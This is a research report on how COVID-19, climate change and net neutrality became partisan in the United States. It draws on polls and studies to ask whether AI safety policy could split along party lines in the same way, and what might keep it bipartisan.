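Three research teams tracked how the public responded. *Polarization and public health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count weekly visits to shops, restaurants and other places in each county, adjusting for state policies, local cases and deaths, population density and other differences between counties. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) surveyed 3,000 adults from March 20 to 23, about a week after Trump declared a national emergency. *Partisan Pandemic* (Joshua Clinton and colleagues, 2020) used just over 1.1 million responses collected between April 4 and September 10. Vanderbilt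 University summarizes that study in *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020). The table adds a March poll cited in *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025).

| 2020 | Measure | Difference between the parties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Visits to shops, restaurants and other places | No significant difference | Allcott and colleagues |
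| March | Approve of canceling large gatherings | Democrats 89%, Republicans 84% | Baxter-King and colleagues |
| March 20–23 | Had avoided gatherings | Democrats 12 points higher | Gadarian and colleagues |
| March 20–23 | Had avoided contact with others | Democrats 17 points higher | Gadarian and colleagues |
| Week of April 6 | Visits to shops, restaurants and other places | 11.5% higher in strongly Republican counties | Allcott and colleagues |
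| Week of May 11 | Visits to shops, restaurants and other places | 15.2% higher in strongly Republican counties | Allcott and colleagues |
| September | Social activities per day | Republicans had nearly twice as many | Vanderbilt University |

The county figures compare a place where Trump won 81% of the 2016 vote with one where he won 41%. By the week of April 6, visits had fallen 64% from their January level, and the difference between the two kinds of county was equivalent to only 6.5% of that fall. By the week of May 11 it was equivalent to 15%. So people in both parties did change their behavior in response to the danger at first, and the partisan difference grew as they started going out again. Ordinary voters took weeks to follow the politicians on COVID-19, compared with about two decades on abortion.

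The surveys differ somewhat on when the split began. Clinton's team found that Republicans and Democrats were similarly worried in the first month, and that Republicans' worry declined from April, whereas Gadarian and colleagues found clear differences in late March. Gadarian's survey relied on people's own reports, and Democrats may have exaggerated their precautions. But the phone data also show a gap growing through March, which makes the earlier date more likely.

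None of these three studies proves that leaders caused the split. Republicans were less likely to live in the dense cities that the virus hit first, and the statistical adjustments may not capture every difference between the two groups. Still, other findings suggest that leaders and the media contributed. Clinton's team found that party had the largest effect among people who consumed the most news, as Zaller's model predicts. Allcott and colleagues cite three studies in which people distanced less after near-random exposure to news sources that played down the virus.

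Republicans also seem to have believed what they told interviewers. In an April survey, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,000 people to predict the number of new cases that month. Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 on average and strong Republicans about 174,000. Offering half the sample money for accuracy did not narrow this gap, though it did narrow the gap on a more openly political question.

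Following party leaders doesn't explain everything, however. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) found that people in Republican areas moved around relatively more when governments tightened restrictions, but relatively less when deaths rose. That looks more like dislike of the restrictions than indifference to the disease. But Clinton's team found little evidence that rising deaths made Republicans move around less, so the question is still open.

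### Canada's agreement between parties

Canadian politicians responded differently. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) collected tweets from 292 MPs' accounts and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19 up to March 28. Members of all three main national parties promoted distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions, and none of the tweets suggested that concern about the virus was exaggerated.

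The public showed little partisan division either. Across 87 municipalities, the Conservative vote share was not significantly related to how often people searched for "coronavirus". In an early April survey of 2,499 people, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they socially distanced, after adjustment for ideology and demographics. Ideology did make a difference, with consistently left-wing Canadians rating the threat at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and consistently right-wing Canadians rating it at 0.71.

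Canadians therefore could have split along party lines, but no party leader was encouraging them to. This is probably the best evidence that the American split was avoidable, though the two countries differ in many other ways. The comparison also covers only the first weeks, before the economic costs of lockdown had accumulated.

### Vaccines and deaths

Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, found that American partisans continued to differ in behavior and belief until at least February 2021, even when they were at heightened risk of dying. Mandates also differed by party. From October 2020 to February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask mandates had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, according to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*.

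A party's voters may not support a policy its leaders once claimed credit for if those leaders stop defending it. A Republican administration sponsored the development of the COVID-19 vaccines, and *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter*, an analysis of 14,519 tweets from 2020, found Republican legislators more likely to celebrate the program's speed and success. Yet by October 2021, 91% of Democrats and only 62% of Republicans had been vaccinated, according to figures in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). Larsen and colleagues say that Republican leaders often amplified false claims about the vaccines, and that Trump did little to advertise his support for them after leaving office.

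Some people probably died because they chose not to be vaccinated. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, linked 538,159 deaths in Ohio and Florida to voter records from 2017. They used the pattern of deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many to expect in each party, then calculated how far actual deaths exceeded that number.

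| Period | Excess deaths, Democrats | Excess deaths, Republicans | Difference, adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all adults could get vaccines (March 2020–March 2021) | 18.8% | 19.4% | −0.9 points |
| Afterward (April–December 2021) | 18.1% | 25.8% | +7.7 points |

Differences in vaccination could explain the gap's timing and why it was larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. But Wallace and colleagues didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated, and differences in health or insurance may have contributed. The gap was mainly in Ohio. In Florida it was small and not statistically significant, so the result may not apply to the whole country.

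Zaller worried that people might do little more than repeat the opinions they take from leaders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people appear to have acted on such opinions at considerable risk to themselves.

### Trying to reverse the effect

If party cues had discouraged Republicans from getting vaccinated, a cue from Trump might persuade some of them to do it. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) tested this on 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated.

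Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations instead of intentions. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 on YouTube ads showing a 27-second compilation of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. The ads reached about 6 million people in counties chosen at random from areas with low vaccination rates. Their best estimate is 103 extra vaccinations in each of 1,014 counties, or about 104,000 in total, which is roughly one for each dollar spent.

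The evidence for this effect is weak, though the advertisements would be a bargain if it were real. Even if they had done nothing, there was about a 1 in 10 chance of seeing an increase at least that large. When the researchers measured vaccination as a share of the population and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was no longer statistically significant, even by their lenient standard. The effect was largest in counties where Trump's support was less overwhelming.

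An endorsement can also reduce support among the other party's voters. In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues asked 14,946 people how likely they were to take a hypothetical vaccine and told some of them who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement raised intentions among strong Republicans but lowered them among Democrats, and the average fell by 9 points. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, raised the average by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, Trump's endorsement no longer had a negative effect.

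In the second experiment, in spring 2021, Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. That experiment included only people who had not yet been vaccinated, so it can't show that Fauci had lost influence with the public as a whole. But Trump had been attacking Fauci in the meantime, which may well have damaged Fauci's standing with Republicans.

Plain facts and official guidance did better. In June 2021, telling people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended masks only for the unvaccinated raised support for that policy by 6 points, about equally in both parties. In 2022, information about an expected winter surge and the benefits of boosters raised intentions to get one by more than 8 points, with no significant partisan difference. Other factual messages had no effect on anyone. None of the messages closed the gap between the parties, because Democrats and Republicans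 moved in the same direction from different starting points.

### What to expect after an AI disaster

COVID-19 suggests that a serious disaster would not settle the political argument over AI safety, though some advocates may hope it would. Americans in both parties changed their behavior in March 2020, but their leaders interpreted the danger differently, and the parties remained divided even after more than a million deaths.

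An AI disaster would start from a worse position than COVID-19 in one respect, because Trump has already called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, whereas in January 2020 most voters had never heard a party leader mention the coronavirus. Leaders would also have familiar arguments ready. In Congress's early COVID-19 messages, Republicans talked about China and business, which are the two main reasons opponents of AI regulation now give for moving fast. If the disaster involved a Chinese model, Republicans might well demand tougher action against China while opposing new rules for American companies. Democrats would have reason to blame the administration for not regulating sooner, which would encourage Republicans to defend its record.

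The comparison is more encouraging in other respects. The pandemic required hundreds of millions of people to give up work, school and social life for months. Most proposed AI rules would apply to a few companies, so voters would have less personal reason to resist them. This difference could matter if, as Barbalat and Franck's results suggest, Republicans objected more to COVID-19 restrictions than to the idea that the virus was dangerous. Leaders might also avoid playing down a visible disaster if they expected voters to punish them for it. Trump softened his tone in November 2026, so he could still say that events have changed the case for safeguards.

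Much would depend on the first few weeks, when voters would be paying attention and some politicians would still be deciding what to say. A joint statement by Trump and the Democratic leaders of Congress about what had happened would give attentive voters in both parties the same cue. The statement would be easier to write if a technical body that both parties trusted had already investigated smaller incidents. The body's credibility would still depend on politicians. Fauci did not look like a partisan figure in early 2020, but within a year Trump, whom he had advised, was campaigning against him.

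## How climate change became partisan in the United States

Americans took about twenty years to split along party lines over climate change, compared with months for COVID-19. The slower split makes it easier to see what politicians, companies and activists did before voters divided. The history also shows how well early agreement between the parties keeps an issue from becoming partisan, which matters for AI because its politics also began with such agreement.

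### From broad agreement to a 54-point gap

Republican presidents supported international environmental agreements in the 1980s and early 1990s. Ronald Reagan backed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. His administration also helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarizes climate science. President George H. W. Bush supported the UN's first climate treaty, which the Senate approved in 1992 without recording individual votes. Among the public, Democrats in the 1970s were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to tell the General Social Survey that the government spent too little on the environment, but Republicans had almost caught up by the end of the 1980s.

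It was easier to agree then because the 1992 treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Proposals with costs soon followed. In 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed a tax on energy, which Congress replaced with a much weaker tax on gasoline. Some members who had supported the energy tax were hurt by that support in the 1994 midterms, when Republicans took the House for the first time in 40 years. Congress then began inviting about as many climate skeptics as mainstream climate scientists to testify.

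In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. That December Vice President Al Gore flew to Japan to rescue talks on the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits only for rich countries. The administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, where both parties had agreed to oppose the kind of treaty that environmentalists wanted.

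The administration had also been campaigning for the treaty at home. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (2000), Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed the country immediately before and after the campaign. According to Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, national totals stayed much the same, which hid the start of the split. Strong Democrats moved much closer to the administration's position, and strong Republicans moved much further from it.

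Gallup has asked about climate change regularly since then. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, compiled the results up to 2016, and the 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Warming has begun: Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Humans are the main cause: Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
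| 1997 | 52% | 48% | +4 | not asked | not asked | |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | +12 | 70% | 53% | +17 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | +34 | 72% | 40% | +32 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | +41 | 68% | 31% | +37 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | +34 | 84% | 43% | +41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 | 90% | 28% | +62 |

Changes of a few points could be chance, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans had clearly passed 30 points on both questions by 2008. The gap on whether warming had begun had grown since 2001 mostly because Democrats became more convinced that it had, while the gap on human causes had grown mostly because Republicans became less convinced that humans were responsible.

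Leading Republicans still supported action on climate change in 2008. John McCain, the party's presidential nominee, had cosponsored a "cap-and-trade" bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits. His campaign promoted this record on global warming in an advertisement. Newt Gingrich, who had led the Republicans to victory in 1994, appeared with the Democratic House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a separate advertisement and agreed that the country should act.

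Republican politicians changed course over the next two years. Dunlap and colleagues report that on the evening of Barack Obama's inauguration in January 2009, Republican leaders met to plan how to undermine the new administration. In June the House passed the Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. Groups in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, campaigned hard against it. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who wanted action on climate, lost his primary. Some Democrats also opposed the bill. More than one in six House Democrats voted against it, according to *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023). In the Senate, its supporters spent as much effort trying to persuade skeptical Democrats as Republicans, and the bill failed in 2010.

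Voters changed less abruptly than politicians did in 2009 and 2010. Between March 2008 and March 2009, the share of voters who thought warming had begun fell by 10 points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats. The drop came during the financial crisis and before the Waxman–Markey bill, so worry about the economy probably explains more of it than party does.

Since then, federal climate policy has depended largely on who is president. Obama limited emissions by executive action, Trump overturned many of the rules, Biden restored some of them and Trump began reversing those. The Democrats' one major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed on party-line votes. In March 2026 only 6% of Republicans told pollsters at Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

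### Four explanations

Researchers have four main explanations for the split. More than one can be true, but they make different predictions about when the gap should have opened and where it should be widest.

| Explanation | When the gap should open | Where it should be widest |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates allied with Democrats and neglected willing Republicans | After the alliance forms | Where environmentalists worked with only one party |
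| Fossil-fuel companies and allied foundations funded opposition | When proposed laws threaten profits | Where the industry is large and politically active |
| Voters followed party cues | After politicians divide, and first among people who follow the news | Where party leaders disagree |
| People rejected the problem because they disliked the remedies | When costly remedies become prominent | Wherever conservatives dislike taxes and regulation |

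### Did environmentalists neglect Republicans?

In a report for the research group AI Impacts (summarized in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*), Jeffrey Heninger argues that different choices by a few people could have prevented the split. Climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s but did not pursue Republicans who were still receptive. Flawed legislation then gave fossil-fuel companies a chance to ally with Republicans.

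Gore is central to this account. As a congressman, he led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, and in 1992 groups such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party contests, endorsed the Clinton–Gore ticket. In 1989, fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded a group to oppose climate policy, but most conservative think tanks still had no public position on the subject in the mid-1990s. Environmentalists may have missed a chance to win some of them over.

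A critic who reviewed the report as if for an academic conference was fairly persuaded that Clinton and Gore deserved some blame, but thought the report had not established its main conclusion. Heninger reached it largely by ruling out other explanations, with little direct evidence that Republicans would have responded to an approach or that environmentalists had worked exclusively with one party. Heninger also didn't say what the movement should have done instead. Gore's interest in climate change began with a college class taught by a pioneering climate scientist, and environmentalists could not just produce a Republican equivalent.

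The critic suggested that the split may have been inevitable because environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had incompatible interests and were both strong enough to find a party to represent them. On this view, the conflict came in the 1990s because proposals first threatened the companies' profits then. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have pursued serious climate policy, and bipartisanship would have meant agreeing to do very little.

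It is hard to tell from one country's history whether climate change had to become partisan. Republicans supported the Montreal Protocol, so they were willing to regulate some chemicals, but limits on coal and oil would have cost their voters and donors far more. Heninger's practical advice is easier to defend than the historical claim, because approaching conservative think tanks in 1991 would have taken environmentalists little effort, even if the chance of success was small.

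### Industry-funded opposition

Organized denial of climate change began before the parties divided over the issue. The literature review *Climate Change Denial Skepticism* traces it to conservative organizations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that some of the scientists who questioned global warming had earlier questioned the dangers of tobacco smoke. The sociologist Robert Brulle examined 91 organizations that opposed climate action between 2003 and 2010. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year. Many of them also worked on other issues, so only part of that money went to climate.

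The campaign can explain public opinion only if it also reached the public. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula see relatively little evidence that it did so directly, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. George Marshall, founder of Climate Outreach, replied that oil companies and think tanks had supplied the arguments that filled a vacuum. He added that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

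Gallup's polls give Marshall some support. One of the campaign's main claims was that scientists disagreed about global warming. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in global warming fell from 54% to 38%, while the share of Democrats fell from 75% to 68%. The Republican drop was larger than on either question in the table above. A successful campaign would have had about this effect, whether voters heard its claims directly or from conservative politicians and media. But leaked emails between climate scientists also caused a public controversy in late 2009, and the polls can't separate its effect from the campaign's.

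### Whose messages moved Republicans?

If voters were following party leaders, the most attentive voters should have been the most divided. Education is a rough stand-in for attention. Dunlap and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2008, 58% of Democrats without a college degree thought warming had begun, compared with 43% of Republicans without one. Among graduates, the figures were 79% and 49%, a gap twice as large. From 2009 to 2016, the gap was 29 points among people without degrees and 45 points among graduates.

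Conservative values alone don't easily explain why well-informed conservatives are more skeptical of climate change. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which some conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical of climate change, but following the news had no influence on their views about evolution. In the 1990s, before the media depicted climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it.

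Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern about climate change from 2002 to 2013, then estimated how extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, political leaders and advocacy groups influenced it. Political leaders, advocacy groups, weather and the economy all affected concern. Media coverage did too, but it largely followed politicians and the economy. They found that giving the public scientific information had no effect, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent a partisan split over AI by publishing more research on the risks.

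This evidence does not show whether Republican or Democratic leaders drove Republicans toward skepticism. If Republican leaders did, advocates mainly need to keep those leaders from attacking the cause. If Democratic leaders did, one party's support for an issue can repel the other party's voters even when those voters' own leaders have said little about it.

Merkley and Stecula (2020) concluded in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic messages about climate change caused a backlash. They measured climate skepticism with nearly 200 polls, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014, and used automated text analysis to track messages in the news. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans added evidence that these cues affected skepticism.

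The order of events is important to their argument. In an earlier study of news coverage, published in 2018, the same researchers found that Democratic messages were more common than Republican ones and consistently favored action. Republican messages remained ambiguous until Obama became president. Many Republican voters therefore became skeptical before their own leaders clearly told them to. The share of Republican voters who blamed climate change on human activity had fallen to 40% by 2008, when their party nominated McCain.

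Still, the polls don't show a clear backlash when one seems most likely. Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in May 2006 and won an Academy Award in February 2007. From March 2006 to March 2007, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun went from 45% to 46%, and the share who blamed human activity went from 44% to 46%. The share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose by 4 points, which could be chance.

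In quarterly national polls, a backlash against Democrats would also look much the same as a response to companies and conservative groups campaigning against a climate law. Democrats talk about climate change most when a law seems possible, which is also when those opponents campaign hardest.

Even if Merkley and Stecula are right, recruiting Republican champions early looks more useful than asking Democratic ones to be silent. In a national survey experiment, Tesler found evidence that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. Republicans probably react most strongly to Democratic messages when they hear nothing clear from their own side. Similarly, in the vaccine experiment, Trump's endorsement put Democrats off only when Fauci's did not accompany it.

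### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies that tested this idea. In one experiment, participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures and then evaluated a policy response. When the response was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated, compared with 55% when the response relied on the free market, for example through green technology (Duke Today, 2014). The proposed policy did not affect Democrats' beliefs.

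The fourth study, which was about crime, found the same effect among liberals. Supporters of gun control became more skeptical of the problem when they disliked the solution.

A 33-point difference from changing only the proposed policy is very large, though views measured in a single survey may not last. The effect helps explain why Republicans came to reject climate science as well as climate policy. It explains the timing less well, because Reagan's Republicans also disliked regulation. Perhaps Republicans had little reason to doubt the science until the energy tax and Kyoto made the costs concrete.

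The history of cap and trade also suggests that choosing a remedy the other side likes is not enough to keep an issue bipartisan. George H. W. Bush signed this market-based policy into law in 1990 to reduce acid rain, and McCain supported using it to cut carbon emissions. But when a Democratic president asked for it in 2009, almost every House Republican voted against it.

### Why the American gap is larger than others

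In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 wealthy economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. In seven of them, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea, left and right did not differ significantly. The gap between left and right in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other economy surveyed.

Solution aversion, or doubting a problem because you dislike the proposed solutions, might explain why the left is more willing than the right to act on climate change in several countries. But conservatives elsewhere also dislike taxes and regulation, so it can't explain why the partisan gap is so much larger in the United States. General hostility between parties doesn't explain it either, because France and South Korea are highly partisan on other subjects but less divided on climate change.

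Cues from party leaders fit the pattern better. Tesler found that the United States was the only country where greater interest in politics significantly predicted both more climate skepticism among conservatives and more belief in climate change among liberals. Britain's Conservatives received different cues. Margaret Thatcher called for international action on climate at the UN in 1989, and the party later backed the Climate Change Act of 2008.

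Cues from American leaders don't explain why the leaders themselves divided. One plausible reason is the influence of the fossil fuel industry. The United States produces a great deal of oil, gas and coal, and companies there can spend heavily on politics. Australia, another large coal producer, repealed its carbon tax in 2014 after a change of government. Egan and Mullin add that Republican voters are concentrated in jobs and places that depend on carbon-intensive industries, so Republican politicians were partly responding to their constituents' interests.

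The most likely account combines several of these explanations. Industry and local economic interests gave Republican politicians a motive to oppose climate policy, and messages from both parties spread the division to voters. People who disliked the proposed remedies found skeptical arguments easier to accept. Environmentalists' neglect of Republicans may also have helped the divide form, but the international evidence does little to test that explanation.

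### How AI compares

Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025, as they had been about equally likely to believe in global warming in 1997. The gap on global warming then grew to 34 points in eleven years, so starting with similar views does little to prevent a later partisan divide. In September 2026, the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast. That is already larger than either climate gap in 2001, although the questions are too different for a precise comparison.

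Many proposed remedies for AI risk, such as new regulators and international agreements, resemble the ones Republicans disliked for climate change. Solution aversion predicts that Republicans who dislike these remedies will start to doubt the risk. Most Republicans still want more regulation of AI, perhaps because they expect technology companies to bear the cost, whereas an energy tax would have raised their own bills. Some Democrats might likewise decide that the danger was exaggerated if the main proposal were to give the Trump administration control over the leading AI developers.

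Politicians sometimes support protection against a danger without accepting the argument about its cause. Egan and Mullin note that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, committed billions of dollars to wetlands restoration and flood resilience while blocking emissions policies and avoiding any mention of climate change. An equivalent for AI might be funding to protect power grids and banks from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Such measures would do little to prevent loss of control over AI systems, just as flood defenses don't reduce emissions.

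AI companies are organizing against regulation too. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This super PAC, a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates, supports candidates in both parties who oppose strict AI rules. Funding both parties is better for bipartisanship than funding one, but it may not last. Fossil-fuel companies also had no strong tendency to support Republicans before the 1990s.

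A more hopeful sign is that several AI companies have asked for federal action. A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, argues that they have done so for years, partly because they need federal action to deliver the returns their investors demand. But climate advocates also had corporate allies in 2007, when General Electric, DuPont and other large companies joined environmental groups in calling for mandatory limits on emissions. Waxman–Markey still did not become law, and some later analyses blamed environmental groups for relying on corporate partners instead of building grassroots support.

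The biggest difference between climate change and AI risk may be who spoke first. Gore was the leading political voice on climate change for years before Republicans turned against it. No Democrat is so closely identified with AI risk, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Mike Rogers have also warned about it. But Republican leaders sent mixed messages on climate until 2009, whereas Trump dismissed the fear of an AI takeover early and clearly. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, Obama's effort to make AI a top Democratic priority is also a risk unless Republicans are visibly making the same case.

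Some people interested in AI safety think that climate change is a poor guide. They argue that most countries treat it as a bipartisan issue, and that American polarization has held back progress less than the practical problems of carrying out policies have. The spread of clean energy gives their argument some support. By Egan and Mullin's calculation, four solidly Republican states (Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas) had 38% of the country's clean-power capacity, largely because they have plenty of wind and sun, which landowners can profit from whether or not they believe in climate change.

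Companies build wind turbines when they are cheap or profitable. If researchers find a way to make AI models safe that companies would adopt for the same reason, a split between the parties might do limited harm. If safety instead requires companies to give up a commercial lead, governments will probably have to compel them, and partisanship could do more damage than it has on climate.

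## How net neutrality and content moderation acquired party labels

Past fights over technology policy are closer precedents for AI than climate is, because they involved many of the same companies and politicians. Ted Cruz and John Thune, who were among the first Republicans to attack President Obama's internet rules in 2014, were both working on AI bills in 2026. Net neutrality, the legal liability of social media platforms and the removal of online misinformation each became partisan in a different way. In the fight over misinformation, Republicans adopted the word "censorship", which some of them later used against AI safety.

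### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. A provider may not block a lawful website, slow it down or sell it a "fast lane". The idea had Republican support before it became a Democratic cause. Briglauer and Yoo (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of Net Neutrality Rules in the Mobile Sector*, recount that in 2004 the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under George W. Bush endorsed its basic principles. The agency then adopted them as a nonbinding statement.

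The FCC adopted binding net neutrality rules under Obama, but a court struck down the first version because the agency had used the wrong legal approach. On November 10, 2014, Obama asked the agency to try again by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, which would bring it under a law originally written for telephone companies (Obama, *Statement on Internet Neutrality*, 2014). Cruz replied the same day that net neutrality was "Obamacare for the Internet" (Washington Examiner, *Ted Cruz calls net neutrality 'Obamacare for the Internet'*, 2014). Thune objected that the plan would make the internet a "government-regulated utility" (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Statement on President's Net Neutrality Announcement*, 2014). The Washington Examiner reported that several Democrats who had endorsed net neutrality only tentatively now fully backed the president's plan. The Washington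 Times (2014) called the dispute one of the first partisan policy clashes since the midterms, which Republicans had won six days before Obama's statement.

Researchers at the University of Delaware polled the public shortly before Obama spoke and found that 81% of Americans opposed fast lanes. Techdirt reported that Republicans, at 85%, were slightly more opposed than Democrats. When the researchers asked again a year later, opposition had fallen to 71% and the parties had divided (University of Delaware's *Internet opinions*, 2015). Republicans accounted for much of the change, according to Delaware Public Media. The researchers blamed the exchange between Obama and Cruz, which is plausible, but the FCC had also adopted its new rules in the meantime, so some Republicans may have been reacting to the regulation itself. In the 2015 survey, 48% of respondents opposed "government regulation"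 to achieve net neutrality, although most of them disliked the fast lanes it would prevent.

Later polls differ widely on how divided voters were. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave registered voters a short briefing and arguments on both sides before asking their views. It did this just before the FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 (*Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality*), in 2018 (*Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists*), and again in 2022. HuffPost and YouGov asked people about the repeal without a briefing, and the row below covers only those who had heard of net neutrality.

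| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose repeal, after a briefing | Program for Public Consultation, December 2017 | 89% | 75% | +14 |
| Oppose repeal, no briefing | HuffPost, December 2017 | 85% | about 25% | about +60 |
| Oppose repeal, after a briefing | Program for Public Consultation, 2018 | 90% | 82% | +8 |
| Support bringing the rules back, after a briefing | Program for Public Consultation, early 2022 | 82% | 65% | +17 |

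Most Republicans supported net neutrality after being briefed on what it does. Without a briefing, 43% of Republicans backed their party's repeal and many were unsure. Even so, more Republicans opposed internet fast lanes than accepted them, by 18 points. AI polls show a similar pattern: Republicans and Democrats differ little on whether the public needs protection, but widely on how well Trump has handled the issue.

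This support did little to restrain Republican politicians, probably because so few voters were thinking about net neutrality. In 2014, fewer than half of Americans had heard of it.

### Ten years of reversals

The FCC has five members, and no more than three may come from one party, so a new president can usually change its majority. The commission adopted net neutrality rules under Obama in February 2015, repealed them under Trump in December 2017, and restored them under Biden in April 2024. All three votes were 3 to 2 along party lines, as Fortune (2024) reported of the 2024 vote. Before the 2017 repeal, Brookings warned that a future Democratic administration could undo it.

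Courts at first accepted these reversals under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The same appeals court upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, and in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), three Sixth Circuit judges interpreted the law themselves. They held that broadband is an "information service", which the FCC may not regulate like a telephone company, and wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". Advocates failed to get a rehearing and decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185*.

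The economic cost of the reversals is hard to estimate. Briglauer and Yoo think the rules probably did more harm than good by discouraging investment, but they acknowledge that empirical research is sparse. Free Press (2024), a group that campaigned for the rules, found that no internet provider had mentioned net neutrality on its investor calls covering 2023, even though the FCC was about to restore the rules. If uncertainty about regulation had been holding back billions of dollars of investment, executives would probably have mentioned it.

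The advocates' losses are clearer. They won two votes at the FCC, but the 2015 rules lasted about three years, and a court suspended the 2024 rules before ruling against them. Only state rules remain, in places such as California and Washington. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that national providers may follow them everywhere as a result. Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?* points out that states can't fill every gap, for example in emergency communications.

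AI safety advocates could lose a federal rule in the same two ways. A president can reverse what an earlier president's agency did, and since 2024 judges have had less reason to accept an agency's claim that an old law gives it power over a new technology. A testing requirement that Congress writes into law would be much less vulnerable to either, which is one reason the handful of Republican votes needed in the Senate matter so much.

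### Section 230

Many Democrats think social media companies leave up too much harmful material, while many Republicans think they take down too much, especially from conservatives. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and also protects many of their decisions to take posts down. Politicians in both parties have called for its repeal, but the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* describes some bills that would encourage platforms to moderate content and others that would discourage or prevent it.

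A bill can hide this disagreement by not specifying what would replace the current law. In December 2025 five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act (Office of Sen. Lindsey Graham's *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online*, 2025). That even split makes the bill look thoroughly bipartisan by the cosponsor test. But once platforms lost their immunity, those that feared lawsuits might well remove more posts, which many of the bill's Republican supporters would strongly dislike.

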